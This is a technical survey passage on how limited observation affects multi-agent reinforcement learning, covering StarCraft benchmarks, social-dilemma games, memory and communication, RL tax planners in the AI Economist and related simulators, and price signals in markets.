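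In a simplified Zelda, the agents memorised that they should go left, because the key and door were always on the left in training. In the test, both were on the right. The agents still learned to go left when the view was cropped and rotated, apparently because the pixels of their own character showed the original direction. Ye and colleagues had to replace the character with a plain square to remove this cue.

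### StarCraft battles that agents could win without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was for years the most popular test of cooperation with limited sight. Each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI, sees only what is within a fixed radius, and can't send messages. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists partial observability among the difficulties the benchmark was meant to include.

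In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the agent's number and the time step. They used two standard algorithms: MAPPO, a policy-gradient method with a centralised critic, and QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. On several maps, these blind policies won as often as policies with normal sight, and only four of the 14 maps were too hard for both algorithms without sight. The same units started in the same places every time, so a memorised list of moves could win. The sight radius was also so large that teammates saw mostly the same things.

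SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement for SMAC, randomly draws unit types and starting positions for each battle and gives each unit type its true sight range. A blind policy learned nothing useful on any SMACv2 map.

That result shows that agents need their observations, but not that they lose much from what they can't see. *AgentMixer* (2024) reports that policies given the full state did about as well on SMACv2 as policies with the usual partial view. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent's observations helped predict a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate had seen. The observations helped on six of nine old-style maps and two of three new-style maps, which is the same proportion, though three maps is a very small sample.

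Ellis and colleagues had already recognized that random starts might not be enough, and added a harder variant. The first agent to spot an enemy sees it as normal, but each other agent has only a probability p of being able to see that enemy. The game decides whether each agent can see it once, for the whole battle. With six agents against five enemies, the algorithms came close to solving some maps when p was 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates when p was 0.

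They had to close an information leak to get this difference. SMAC normally gives each agent a list of its legal actions. The list includes attacks only on enemies within range, so it reveals enemies that the game is supposed to hide. With the list in place, hiding the enemies made little difference. For the same reason, every point in an information set must offer the same legal moves. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* reports a similar leak in one of its tests, where units could see enemies less than 5 cells away but shoot at a range of 6.

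### How far agents should see

A wider view can do harm in training, although in principle a team with a shared reward can't lose by seeing more, because its members could ignore whatever they don't need. In *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Wu and Wu (2025) trained QMIX on SMAC battles with three sight ranges and the same rules. The table gives average win rates over five runs.

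| Battle | Range 9 | Range 15 | Range 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 (mixed units) | 69% | 57% | 19% |
| Three stalkers against five zealots | 72% | 50% | 29% |
| Eight marines against nine | 45% | 23% | 12% |
| Stalkers and zealots on both sides | 85% | 81% | 78% |

The runs varied widely, especially at long range. Liao and colleagues built the "full state" used in training by joining all the agents' observations, so a longer range changed both what the agents saw and the input to the training algorithm. We can't tell from the results which change caused the harm.

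To fix this, they had a second algorithm choose the sight range at the start of each game, favouring ranges that had recently led to higher rewards. With ranges up to 21 available, this raised the win rate on MMM2 from 19% to 71%. In a foraging game, the algorithm chose short ranges early in training and longer ones later. Agents with a fixed range of 2 learned faster at first in that game but levelled off at a lower level than those with a range of 4 or 6, so the best range depends partly on how long training lasts.

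The effect of a limited view also depends on the algorithm. In a six-player version of the same foraging game, *Escaping Local Views* (2026) compared two methods at view radii of 2, 4 and 8. Its own method earned similar rewards at all three, while the other did much worse at 2 and 4. *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (2025) found that limited visibility improved an agent's performance. The paper's explanation, which is still a guess, is that limited visibility simplified the agent's decisions and forced it to find more robust strategies.

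*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests language models at xiangqi (Chinese chess), gives good reason for caution about all such comparisons. In one condition, the models received no updates of the board and could not use commands to query it. On a selected set of endgames, this condition lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's win rate from 52% to 20% and GPT-5.5's from 51% to under 10%. But most of the apparent effect of not seeing the board came from something else in the set-up. The two conditions had also used different prompts. In a follow-up with nearly identical prompts, Gemini won 42% of games without updates or queries and GPT-5.5 won 38%, only 7 and 2 points below their results with both. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

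### Shared resources and local windows

In a *sequential social dilemma*, each agent benefits most from acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. Leibo and colleagues brought such games into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and in 2021 they released a collection called Melting Pot. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes two Melting Pot games as standard benchmarks. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that agents have stripped bare never recovers. In Clean Up, apples stop growing when waste fills a river, but agents earn nothing for cleaning it.

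*Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises what earlier researchers saw in Harvest, where agents have a fixed view radius. The agents first explored, then depleted the apples until everyone's rewards collapsed. Eventually they learned to use a beam that temporarily removes a rival from the game. The apples then recovered because fewer agents were eating them, although none had learned to eat less.

Agents can neglect a shared resource even without a limited view. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), ordinary self-interested agents rarely cleaned the river even when they saw the whole map. A small window could still contribute, since an agent that sees only nearby cells may not notice that the orchard is running out. Comparing different papers doesn't settle whether it does. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under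 Social Dilemmas* (2026), for example, makes a version of Commons Harvest fully visible but also shrinks it to an 8×8 grid with two agents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of visibility.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) offers a similar guess about hidden rewards. Its language-model agents cleaned a river at first and then increasingly left the work to others. They may have overlooked how much cleaning contributed to their harvest because they saw only their own rewards. Testing this would require showing them the others' rewards as well.

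Mohamed and colleagues varied access to rewards in agents designed to care about one another. During training, some agents received the others' actual rewards, while the rest received only the others' observations and actions. Each agent in the second group learned to predict its own reward from its own observations and actions, then used that model to estimate how well the others were doing.

With the whole map visible, both kinds of agent learned to clean. The most productive group in Clean Up knew the true rewards and valued the others' success. It collected about 1,530 apples per game, but two of its five members did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A group that estimated rewards and disliked inequality collected about 12% less, and each member did about a fifth of the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, groups that knew the true rewards collected the most, though nearly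 all of the extra apples went to one agent.

The researchers then cut the view to a 15×15 window, which covers at most half the map in Clean Up and 37% in Commons Harvest. Both views were centred on the agent, so the frame of reference stayed the same. Agents that valued the others' success and applied this directly in the policy update maintained their production in Clean Up. Cooperation among the inequality-averse agents collapsed, even though their estimates of the others' rewards were as accurate as before.

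The cause was a look-ahead term that estimates how much each agent is about to earn. The term had helped when agents had a full view, because it stopped a cleaner from looking poor when it would soon be eating apples. With small windows, the estimates for different agents came from different parts of the map, and agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist. Removing the term partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents that knew the true rewards destroyed their cooperation. Because the researchers tested both changes, this is unusually good evidence that a limited view caused a particular behaviour. Their totals for the two views are less comparable, since they retuned the agents with small windows and trained them for 7 million steps instead of 5 million.

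*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tested whether agents benefit from seeing what others do. Its agents have a 7×9 window onto a Minecraft-like world and can complete 22 achievements. Trained experts were placed in the world and made either visible or invisible to a learner. In both cases the experts acted normally and left the same tools behind. Learners averaged 14.4 achievements with visible experts and 15.4 with invisible ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. One likely reason is that agents seldom stayed within sight of each other. They still benefited from one another's work. In runs without experts, more than 90% of the crafting tables agents used had been built by another agent.

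Seeing actions can matter more directly in a game with an opponent. *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) tested this in twelve small matrix games by hiding the opponent's move from the learner in a random share of rounds. When the learner saw only 40% of the opponent's moves, the regret of the paper's own method, which models the opponent, was 12% higher than when it saw them all. PPO, a general policy-gradient method, had more than twice as much regret with every move visible, and its regret hardly changed when moves were hidden.

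### What memory recovers

An agent can partly make up for a limited view by remembering what it saw earlier. In Clean Up with the 15×15 window, Mohamed and colleagues found that their best cooperators produced more and shared the output more evenly when their networks had memory.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, isolated the role of memory in a game without a map. Four agents each chose an action and predicted what the others would choose, and all shared a reward for correct predictions. Each agent saw at most the previous actions of its two neighbours. Some networks had memory, some did not, and some received no observations.

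When all four agents learned together, even the blind ones scored about 9, compared with 10 for agents with both sight and memory. The agents had settled on conventions, and they don't need to see each other if everyone always picks the same action. When the researchers replaced two of the agents with unfamiliar partners that followed fixed policies, scores fell to between 4 and 5 for every type of agent.

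They then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions and started each game at a random point in the cycle. No convention could work, because a learner had to find out where in the cycle its partners were. Agents with memory learned to do this, agents without it did worse, and blind agents failed. The networks were the same kinds as before, so whether they learned to use memory depended on whether the task required it.

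Many standard tasks don't require memory. In Tessera and colleagues' 2026 audit of 37 cooperative scenarios, memory clearly improved the results in only 16. It helped on all twelve StarCraft-style maps but not in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Memory might still be useful in Hanabi, since the two algorithms in the audit may have failed to learn how to use it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) proposes checking, before a benchmark is used, that agents given more of the state do better than agents given less, with everything else about equal. If they don't, the benchmark can't measure how well an algorithm copes with hidden state.

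### What communication recovers

Messages can supply facts that an agent never saw and so can't remember. The 2026 audit includes a simple task of this kind, in which a speaker sees the goal but can't move, and a listener can move but doesn't know the goal. The speaker can send only a signal of three numbers. Tessera and colleagues measured how much one agent's past helped to predict the other's next action, and found a stronger link here than in two related tasks. They didn't train a version with the channel closed, so they couldn't measure how much the messages helped. The messages are still fairly clearly important, because the listener has no other source of information about the goal.

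When agents have different goals, sharing everything can make learning harder. *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025) compared agents with and without limits on how far they could see and which other agents they could learn from. In one scenario, agents with both limits did best. The paper attributes this to unrestricted agents learning irrelevant information from others with different goals. Communication could also harm an individual agent's performance, as when one that had done well alone gradually got worse after it began coordinating with a weaker partner.

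## A simulated economy: workers with a local view and a tax planner who cannot see skill

In a simulated economy with taxes, one learner, the *social planner*, controls part of the others' rewards by setting tax rates for the whole population. It tries to improve some measure of social welfare but cannot see how skilled each worker is. Economists had studied this problem for decades before anyone applied reinforcement learning to it.

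### Taxing income when skill is hidden

Suppose one worker can earn $40 an hour and another $20. A government that could see these wages could charge the first worker a fixed sum and give it to the second. The first worker would owe that sum regardless of hours worked, so every extra hour would still pay the full $40.

Real governments see incomes instead. An income of $800 a week may come from the low-wage worker working 40 hours or the high-wage worker working 20. The government can't tell the two apart, so it has to charge both the same tax. If it heavily taxes income above $800, the high-wage worker may cut back to 20 hours.

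According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, William Vickrey put this problem into mathematical form in 1945 but could not solve it. Mirrlees (1971) solved it in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*. *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* explains that the difficulty comes from people choosing their own hours. If the government could set hours as well as taxes, it could reach the first-best outcome. Because it can't, it must accept a second-best compromise between equality and total output.

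In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula that expresses the best tax rates in terms of quantities a government can estimate:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) · e(z))

- τ(z) is the marginal tax rate at income z, meaning the share the government takes of the next dollar.
- G(z) is how much society values an extra dollar for people who earn more than z, compared with an extra dollar for the average person.
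- a(z) is large when many people earn about z and few earn more. A higher rate at z discourages the first group from working and raises money from the second.
- e(z) is the *elasticity* of income: the percentage by which income rises when people get to keep 1% more of each extra dollar.

The formula needs only the distribution of incomes and an estimate of how strongly people respond to taxes, so the planner can use it without knowing anyone's skill. However, it assumes that everyone decides once how much to work, and that one person's decision doesn't affect what others earn.

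### The Gather-Trade-Build economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) dropped both assumptions and used reinforcement learning to look for good tax rates. The experiment is old and small by current standards, but it is still the usual starting point for tax simulators.

Workers in the simulated economy move around a grid, collect wood and stone, and trade them for coins. A worker can also use one wood and one stone to build a house, which pays between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's building skill. Every action takes some labour. A worker's reward is the change in its utility, which rises with coins (though each extra coin adds less) and falls with labour.

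An episode has ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules. Every worker faces the same schedule, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

| | Each worker sees | The planner sees |
|---|---|---|
| **Map** | An 11×11 window centred on itself | Nothing |
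| **Skill** | Its own | Nothing |
| **Wood, stone and coins** | Its own | Everyone's |
| **Open orders to buy and sell** | Its own, and the number from others at each price | The total number at each price |
| **Past trades** | Average prices and the number of trades at each price | The same |
| **Taxes** | Current rates, including the rate on its own next coin | Current rates |
| **Last year's incomes** | A sorted list without names | Each worker's income |

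With four workers the map is 25×25, so a worker sees at most 19% of it. With ten workers it is 40×40, and the share falls to 8%.

The simulator's rules are complete and never change, but the learners start without knowing them. A new worker has to discover that houses need both wood and stone, and the planner has to discover that high taxes can discourage work. In Mirrlees's theory, by contrast, the government knows how people weigh income against effort and how common each level of skill is, and the only thing it doesn't know is how skilled each individual is. During training, each learner estimates its future reward from its own observations, without a centralised critic.

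Skill is less well hidden than the table suggests. Zheng and colleagues used the same set of skill levels in every episode, so the planner could gradually learn that set. The planner also sees every worker's goods at every step. If a worker's wood and stone each drop by one while its coins rise by 23, the worker has almost certainly built a house and has a building skill of 23. A planner with memory could learn a builder's skill from a single house, but it could not set a separate tax for that worker, because everyone faces the same schedule. The shared schedule preserves Mirrlees's problem better than the limits on what the planner sees.

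### Training the workers and the planner together

The workers' best behaviour depends on the taxes, and the best taxes depend on how the workers respond. If the workers and the planner all start learning at once, training can easily collapse. At first, most of a worker's actions require labour and few earn coins, so the worker may learn to do nothing. Random high taxes make this worse by taking what little it earns.

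Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties gradually:

1. For the first 50 million steps there were no taxes, and the cost of labour rose slowly to its full level.
2. Training then continued for another billion steps with taxes, under a cap on tax rates that also rose slowly.
3. An entropy bonus kept the planner's tax rates highly random at first. The researchers then weakened it so that the planner could begin to favour rates that raised welfare.

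The random rates exposed the workers to many tax schedules. Since workers can see the current rates, they could learn how to respond to each schedule before the planner settled on one.

When the researchers weakened the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve. The planner learns from the welfare that follows its tax rates, and those results are misleading while workers are still learning. For example, workers who haven't yet learned to build earn almost nothing whether the tax rate is 10% or 90%, so a high rate appears harmless. If the planner then settles on 90%, the workers have little reason to learn to build. Even when the researchers weakened the bonus gradually, the planner's reward fell at first and swung widely before it rose.

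Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, found a similar effect using a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both the planner and 100 workers. These agents don't update any network weights. They adjust by reading a record of what they tried earlier and how well it worked. Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year, which is the time workers have to adapt before rates change again:

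| Steps per tax year | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62% |
| 16 | 65% |
| 64 | 85% |
| 128 | 90% |
| 256 | 90% |

Workers took about 120 steps to adjust fully to new rates, which fits the improvement levelling off at 128. Runs with longer tax years had more steps in total but gave the planner fewer tax years to experiment in, about 23 at the longest setting compared with about 39 at the shortest, so extra attempts by the planner don't explain the improvement.

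### Specialisation

The workers in Zheng and colleagues' simulation divided the labour among themselves. Those with low building skill gathered and sold wood and stone, while those with high skill bought these materials and built houses. Nobody programmed these roles. All the workers used the same neural network, so they behaved differently only because they observed different things, including their own skill.

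The paper attributes the specialisation entirely to differences in skill, but the map probably contributed. On the four-worker map, the least skilled worker starts in a quarter with wood, the next in a quarter with stone, and the most skilled in a quarter with neither. The most skilled worker can see only five cells in each direction, so it may start with no materials in view, but it can always see market prices. This would encourage it to buy materials instead of looking for them. Elsewhere, the paper lists access to resources alongside skill as a main driver of specialisation.

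Zheng and colleagues don't report running the same economy with several window sizes, which would show how much the limited view matters. The nearest evidence comes from *EconoJax* (Ponse, Plaat and colleagues, 2025), a faster version of the economy with no map. Its 100 workers still specialised in gathering and selling or in buying and building, so specialisation doesn't require a local view. However, the workers also had different gathering skills, which gave them another reason to specialise.

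Sharing one network might make the workers more alike than if each had learned independently. Ponse and colleagues compared shared and separate networks in economies with 4 and 12 kinds of resource. They found no notable difference in the workers' rewards or in how varied their actions were. These runs had no taxes, so they don't show whether shared networks affect how workers respond to a planner.

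### Moving income between tax years

High-income workers learned to reduce their taxes by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Zheng and colleagues call this *tax gaming*. Workers in this simulation can't hide income, so it isn't tax evasion.

The strategy saves tax when rates fall at higher incomes. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 39 coins, 60% on coins from 39 to 160, and 10% above that. (These rates are made up, but the brackets are from the simulation.) A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 76.5 coins a year, or 153 in total. If the worker instead earns 300 coins in one year and 20 in the next, the taxes are 90.5 and 2, for a total of 92.5. The worker has earned the same 320 coins and saved 60.5 in tax.

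If tax rates only rise with income, as in a progressive system, workers can never reduce their total tax by earning unevenly, so Zheng and colleagues saw no income shifting under a schedule modelled on US federal rates. Under the learned schedules, the planner lost more revenue as income shifting increased, but it still collected more overall than the other tax systems.

A worker can use the strategy despite its limited view, because it needs to know only the tax rates, its own income and how much of the year has passed. It also has to expect similar rates next year, which was reasonable in *EconoJax* because the trained planner kept its rates steady throughout an episode.

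Mi, Xia and colleagues (2024) also report tax avoidance in *TaxAI*, a simulation with firms, savings and up to 10,000 households. Households trained with one algorithm paid less tax and had higher utility than households following random or conventional strategies. They tended to work and consume less, which is closer to the response Mirrlees studied than to moving income between years.

### Comparison with the Saez tax

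Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in a simple economy where the right answer was known. Each of 100 workers chose their hours once, and the planner's tax rates closely matched those from Saez's formula.

The Gather-Trade-Build economy has two measures of welfare. One is a weighted average of the workers' utilities in which poorer workers count for more. The other multiplies the total number of coins by a measure of equality that runs from 0, when one worker has all the coins, to 1, when all workers have the same number. If four workers have 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins, equality is 0.40 and welfare by this second measure is 40. If taxes change this to 20, 20, 20 and 30, the total falls from 100 to 90, but equality rises to 0.89 and welfare doubles to 80.

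On the map with four open quarters, the learned planner beat the Saez tax on both measures:

| Workers | Gain in weighted utility | Gain in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Over 8% | Over 12% |
| 10 | Over 2% | Over 8.6% |

The gains were smaller with ten workers, but the map was also larger, which changed how much of it each worker could see, so we can't tell which of these changes reduced the gains.

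The Saez tax needs an estimate of elasticity. Zheng and colleagues first estimated it with a standard method, trying a range of flat taxes and measuring how total income changed, which gave about 0.87. They then tried many values in the formula and found that about 3 produced the highest welfare. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, for example, the formula gives a tax rate of 26% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 9% with an elasticity of 3.

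They attribute much of the mismatch to trade between workers. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder buys fewer materials. Prices fall, and so do the incomes of the two least skilled workers, although neither earns enough to pay that rate. Saez's formula leaves out this effect, and it can't be seen under a flat tax, where everyone faces the same rate. This explanation is plausible, but income shifting, which the formula also leaves out, may have contributed too.

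The researchers helped the Saez tax in one respect by giving it the best elasticity they found for each map and objective. They still used one elasticity for all incomes, because separate estimates for each income level were too unstable. The Saez tax also used only the distribution of incomes, while the learned planner could see everyone's goods and the market as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from this extra information and how much came from learning to allow for trade.

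Karten and colleagues got the opposite ranking. In their main test, the language-model planner raised welfare 93% above its level under current US federal rates, while a Saez-style schedule raised it 114%. They found that schedule by searching near the planner's own solution, which gave the search an advantage. Their workers also don't trade, so the interactions that hurt the Saez tax in Zheng and colleagues' economy are mostly absent.

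*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that such rankings depend on the measure of welfare and on which responses to taxes the simulation allows. Even among the simpler tax systems, the ranking could depend on the measure. The Saez tax always beat the US-style schedule on weighted utility, but it often lost on equality times productivity.

### Similar schedules and the question of equilibrium

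The planner learned fairly consistent tax rates across repeated runs in the same setting. Zheng and colleagues trained it five or ten times, with different random seeds, in each of 12 settings (six combinations of map and population, each with two welfare measures). The median distance between two learned schedules was 0.15 for runs in the same setting and 0.57 for runs in different settings. If we treat each schedule as a list of seven rates between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.15 is equivalent to a difference of about 6 percentage points in every bracket, and 0.57 to about 22 points.

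This makes it unlikely that the schedules are random noise, but it doesn't prove that the learners reached an equilibrium. All the runs used the same algorithm, the same kind of network and the same gradual introduction of taxes, so they could all have stopped at the same imperfect result.

A direct test is to freeze everyone else's policy, retrain one agent, and see whether it can do better. The planner is harder to test because it moves first and the workers adapt to its choice, so researchers have to let the workers adjust to a different tax schedule before measuring welfare under it.

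In *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) ran retraining tests in an economy with 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government, and found several clearly different outcomes that each passed as an approximate equilibrium. The outcome the agents reach may depend on the starting conditions and the learning algorithm. They also found that agents trained independently, without a gradual schedule, often failed to learn anything useful.

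Curry and colleagues' test may miss a possible improvement because the retrained agent may not find it, just as an opponent trained to exploit a finished policy may not find a weakness. They also define equilibrium between types of agent, such as consumers and firms, so a single consumer might still gain by acting differently from other consumers.

In *TaxAI*, the choice of algorithm had a large effect on the results. With 100 households and the goal of maximising social welfare, the algorithm with the highest welfare score produced an output per person of 2.8 million, while another produced 17 million with roughly half the welfare score. Results that are consistent across random seeds may therefore still change a lot under a different algorithm.

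Outside researchers have also had trouble repeating the original experiment. Ponse and colleagues ran the published code with four workers for a week, but it ran out of memory after about 150 million of the billion steps. Their own version trained in about four minutes, though it ran on different hardware and had no map.

### Tax schedules without an explanation

A learned tax schedule is easy to read because it has only seven percentages, but it is hard to explain why those percentages are good. With four workers, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. This schedule is neither progressive nor regressive. Zheng and colleagues write that, given the complexity of the simulation, "it is not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of the learned schedules.

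Under the planner's schedule, the less skilled workers earned 9% more from trade than under the other tax systems, and 46% more wealth passed from the most skilled worker to the rest. Incomes above 510 coins were much rarer, and incomes between 204 and 510 were more common. But these results don't explain why the planner needed high rates in the middle of the schedule to produce them.

The tax schedules also changed with the map. In one group of settings, water divides the world into a half with wood and stone and a half with only stone. When the goal was equality times productivity, rates on incomes between 204 and 510 coins were lower than rates on incomes below 84 if the two most skilled workers lived in the richer half, and higher if they lived in the poorer half. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that their method adapts to circumstances. That is reasonable, but a planner that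 exploited quirks of each map would also produce different schedules. Researchers could test between these explanations by changing one feature at a time, such as a single worker's starting place, and checking whether the rates move in a direction that economic theory predicts.

*EconoJax* usually produced tax schedules that are easier to explain. With three brackets modelled on Dutch ones, its planner mostly chose rates that rose with income. In some runs, however, it chose rates that fell with income or followed an M shape, apparently because these pushed people to work more. Ponse and colleagues stress that all these results depend heavily on how they designed the simulation.

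### How much the planner needs to see

Zheng and colleagues didn't show the planner the map because showing it had made no difference to performance in pilot experiments, though they give no figures. The result is plausible, since the planner already sees what everyone owns and what materials cost, and it can't control where anyone goes.

Later simulators gave the planner much less detail about individuals, mainly because their populations were larger. One of them, *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), combines taxes with pensions, banks and interest rates.

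| Source | Simulator | Population | What the tax planner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | AI Economist | 4 or 10 | Each worker's goods and income, and the market |
| Ponse and colleagues | EconoJax | 100 | The mean, median and spread of coins and incomes |
| Karten and colleagues | LLM Economist | 100 | Histograms of income and utility, and past welfare |
| Mi and colleagues | TaxAI | Up to 10,000 | The wage rate, and average wealth, income and productivity for the richest 10% and poorest 50% |
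| Mi and colleagues | EconGym | Up to 10,000 | Public debt, wages, prices, inflation, total output and the distribution of income |

In *EconoJax* the planner still improved on an economy without taxes, so it can do some good without tracking individuals. But two of the planners see things that real tax authorities can't. The *TaxAI* planner receives average productivity for two groups, which partly reveals the skill that Mirrlees assumed to be hidden, and the *LLM Economist* planner sees how satisfied people are.

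These simulators differ in so many other ways that comparing their results can't show how much the information helped. In *EconGym*, for example, the simulated economy lasted seven years when language models controlled taxes, pensions and interest rates, and five when a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did. It lasted 79 years with a Saez tax and learned policies for pensions and interest rates. Poor information about taxpayers might have contributed to the early failures, but so might poor coordination between the three policies. The households in these runs copied behaviour from survey data and did not learn, so they couldn't develop new ways to avoid tax.

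Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, came closer to testing the value of knowing skill. They used the Gather-Trade-Build economy with four workers on the 25×25 map and added two networks to help the planner. The first takes a complete episode and assigns each worker a hidden trait that helps predict what happens next. It never receives the workers' true skills. The second learns to estimate the same traits from the episode so far, so the planner can use them when it sets taxes.

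This planner achieved clearly higher equality than one trained with PPO alone, at about the same productivity. The traits seem to have helped, because a third planner that also practised on a learned model, but without traits, raised equality but greatly lowered productivity. Part of the advantage could still have come from the predictions, which let the planner practise on simulated episodes. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a planner that was given the true skills, which would have shown how much there was to gain. They also acknowledge that the inferred traits can be hard to interpret. A trait that improves predictions might represent a worker's skill, or something correlated with skill, such as where the worker started on the map.

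## Market experiments: learning from prices and other aggregates

The workers in the simulated tax economy could see average prices and the number of orders at each price, but not who had placed the orders. A price is an *aggregate signal*, a summary of many agents' actions that doesn't identify the agents. How well an agent can act on such a summary depends on what else it needs to know and whether its own actions move the price.

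### What a price can reveal

Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that people who use tin don't need to know which of these happened, only that tin now costs more relative to its substitutes. Some of them switch to substitutes, the prices of those rise too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the mine. Hayek thought the result would be imperfect but better than what a central planner could achieve from statistics, because statistics lump together goods that differ in place and quality. The tax planners that see only averages and histograms work from statistics of this kind.

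Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), found a limit to what prices can reveal. In their model, a risky asset returns u = θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Informed traders buy more when θ is high, which raises the price, so the other traders can infer something about θ from the price. They can't infer it exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random and a high price might only mean that supply is short. The price contains the same information as

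w = θ − (aσ²/λ) · (x − x̄)

Here, a measures how much traders dislike risk, σ² is the variance of ε, λ is the share of traders who are informed, x is the supply per trader and x̄ is its average. When more traders are informed, the random supply obscures θ less.

Traders go on paying for information until it is no longer worth the cost. If some but not all of them end up informed, then

Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

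With a · c = 0.05, for example, a trader who sees only the price faces about 10.5% more variance than one who has paid for information. The formula does not include the randomness of supply. If supply becomes more erratic, more traders pay for information, until the price is as informative as before.

If supply did not vary, the price would reveal θ exactly, so nobody would pay to learn it. But if nobody paid, the price could not reflect θ. If the cost was low enough, paying would then be worthwhile again, and the market would have no equilibrium.

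The two arguments are compatible because they concern different decisions. A tin user should use less tin whatever made it scarce. Someone buying an asset needs to know why its price rose, because good news about it is a reason to hold it and a shortage isn't.

### When an aggregate is enough

A *mean-field game* models a very large population in which each agent responds to an aggregate, such as average output, instead of to particular rivals. Each agent can ignore its own effect on the aggregate because that effect is tiny. In equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its forecast of the aggregate, and the policies together produce the aggregate the agents forecast.

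With few agents, the same simplification causes errors. Suppose a good costs nothing to produce and its price is 300 minus twice the average output per seller. If 1,000 sellers produce 100 units each, the price is 100. A seller that treats this price as fixed expects to earn 1,000 more by producing 10 extra units. The extra units lower the price by only 0.02, so the seller earns 997.80 more. With two sellers producing 100 units each, the same 10 extra units lower the price to 90, and the seller's revenue falls from 10,000 to 9,900.

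Experience may not correct the mistake. Suppose each of the two sellers can produce at most 105 units and believes the price does not depend on its output. Both then produce 105, and the price is 90 every time. Each seller forecasts the price correctly, and producing the maximum would be best if the price were fixed. But if one seller cut its output to 97.5, the price would rise to 97.50 and that seller's profit would rise from 9,450 to about 9,506. Neither seller discovers this because neither ever tries producing less.

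The sellers have reached an *empirical evidence equilibrium* (Hamed, Marden and Shamma, 2026, *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*). Each agent fits a simple model to the signals it sees and acts as well as it can according to that model, and the model matches the long-run frequencies of those signals. The model can still be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, a related idea from economics, each agent considers a fixed set of models, possibly all wrong, and believes whichever best fits what it observes.

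Hamed and colleagues studied agents that repeatedly update their models and then their policies. They proved that these agents settle on an empirical evidence equilibrium if their actions affect the environment weakly enough, provided there is one in which each agent's chosen action is strictly better than its alternatives. In their numerical example, two agents each see one of two signals from an environment with four hidden states. The agents settled even when their actions had 90% of the weight in how the environment changed, but one agent's strategy cycled when actions had all the weight. Agents that settle can still be mistaken, as the two sellers are.

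Agents in larger simulated economies also learn from aggregates. In Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, households see every firm's wages and prices but not other households' savings. Firms see the total labour they receive and their total sales, and a central bank sees total output and five quarters of total prices. The researchers compared independent learning with PSRO, which repeatedly adds best replies to a collection of policies. PSRO's policies had lower total regret when each agent could switch to the policy the other method had learned. This is a limited test of equilibrium, since a third policy might have been better still.

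### Prices that form through barter

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that had to learn to trade, whereas many market simulations give agents a working market from the start. The agents move around a map, produce goods, offer to exchange them and consume the ones they prefer. They differ in tastes and in what they produce well. A price here is the rate at which agents swap one good for another.

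Johanson and colleagues note that textbook models assume a great deal of knowledge. A farmer with corn has to know that she would like chickens, that her neighbour has some, that he wants corn, and how to make an exchange. Reinforcement learning agents start without any of this knowledge, so if they trade, they must have learned to.

The agents learned to trade, and when the researchers changed supply or demand, production, consumption and prices moved in the directions economics predicts. In some settings, prices also varied by region depending on what was abundant nearby, and some agents then became merchants. As a made-up example, if one banana buys three apples in one region and one apple in another, an agent can turn one banana into three by carrying apples between them. Like Hayek's tin user, the merchant needs to know the two prices but not why they differ.

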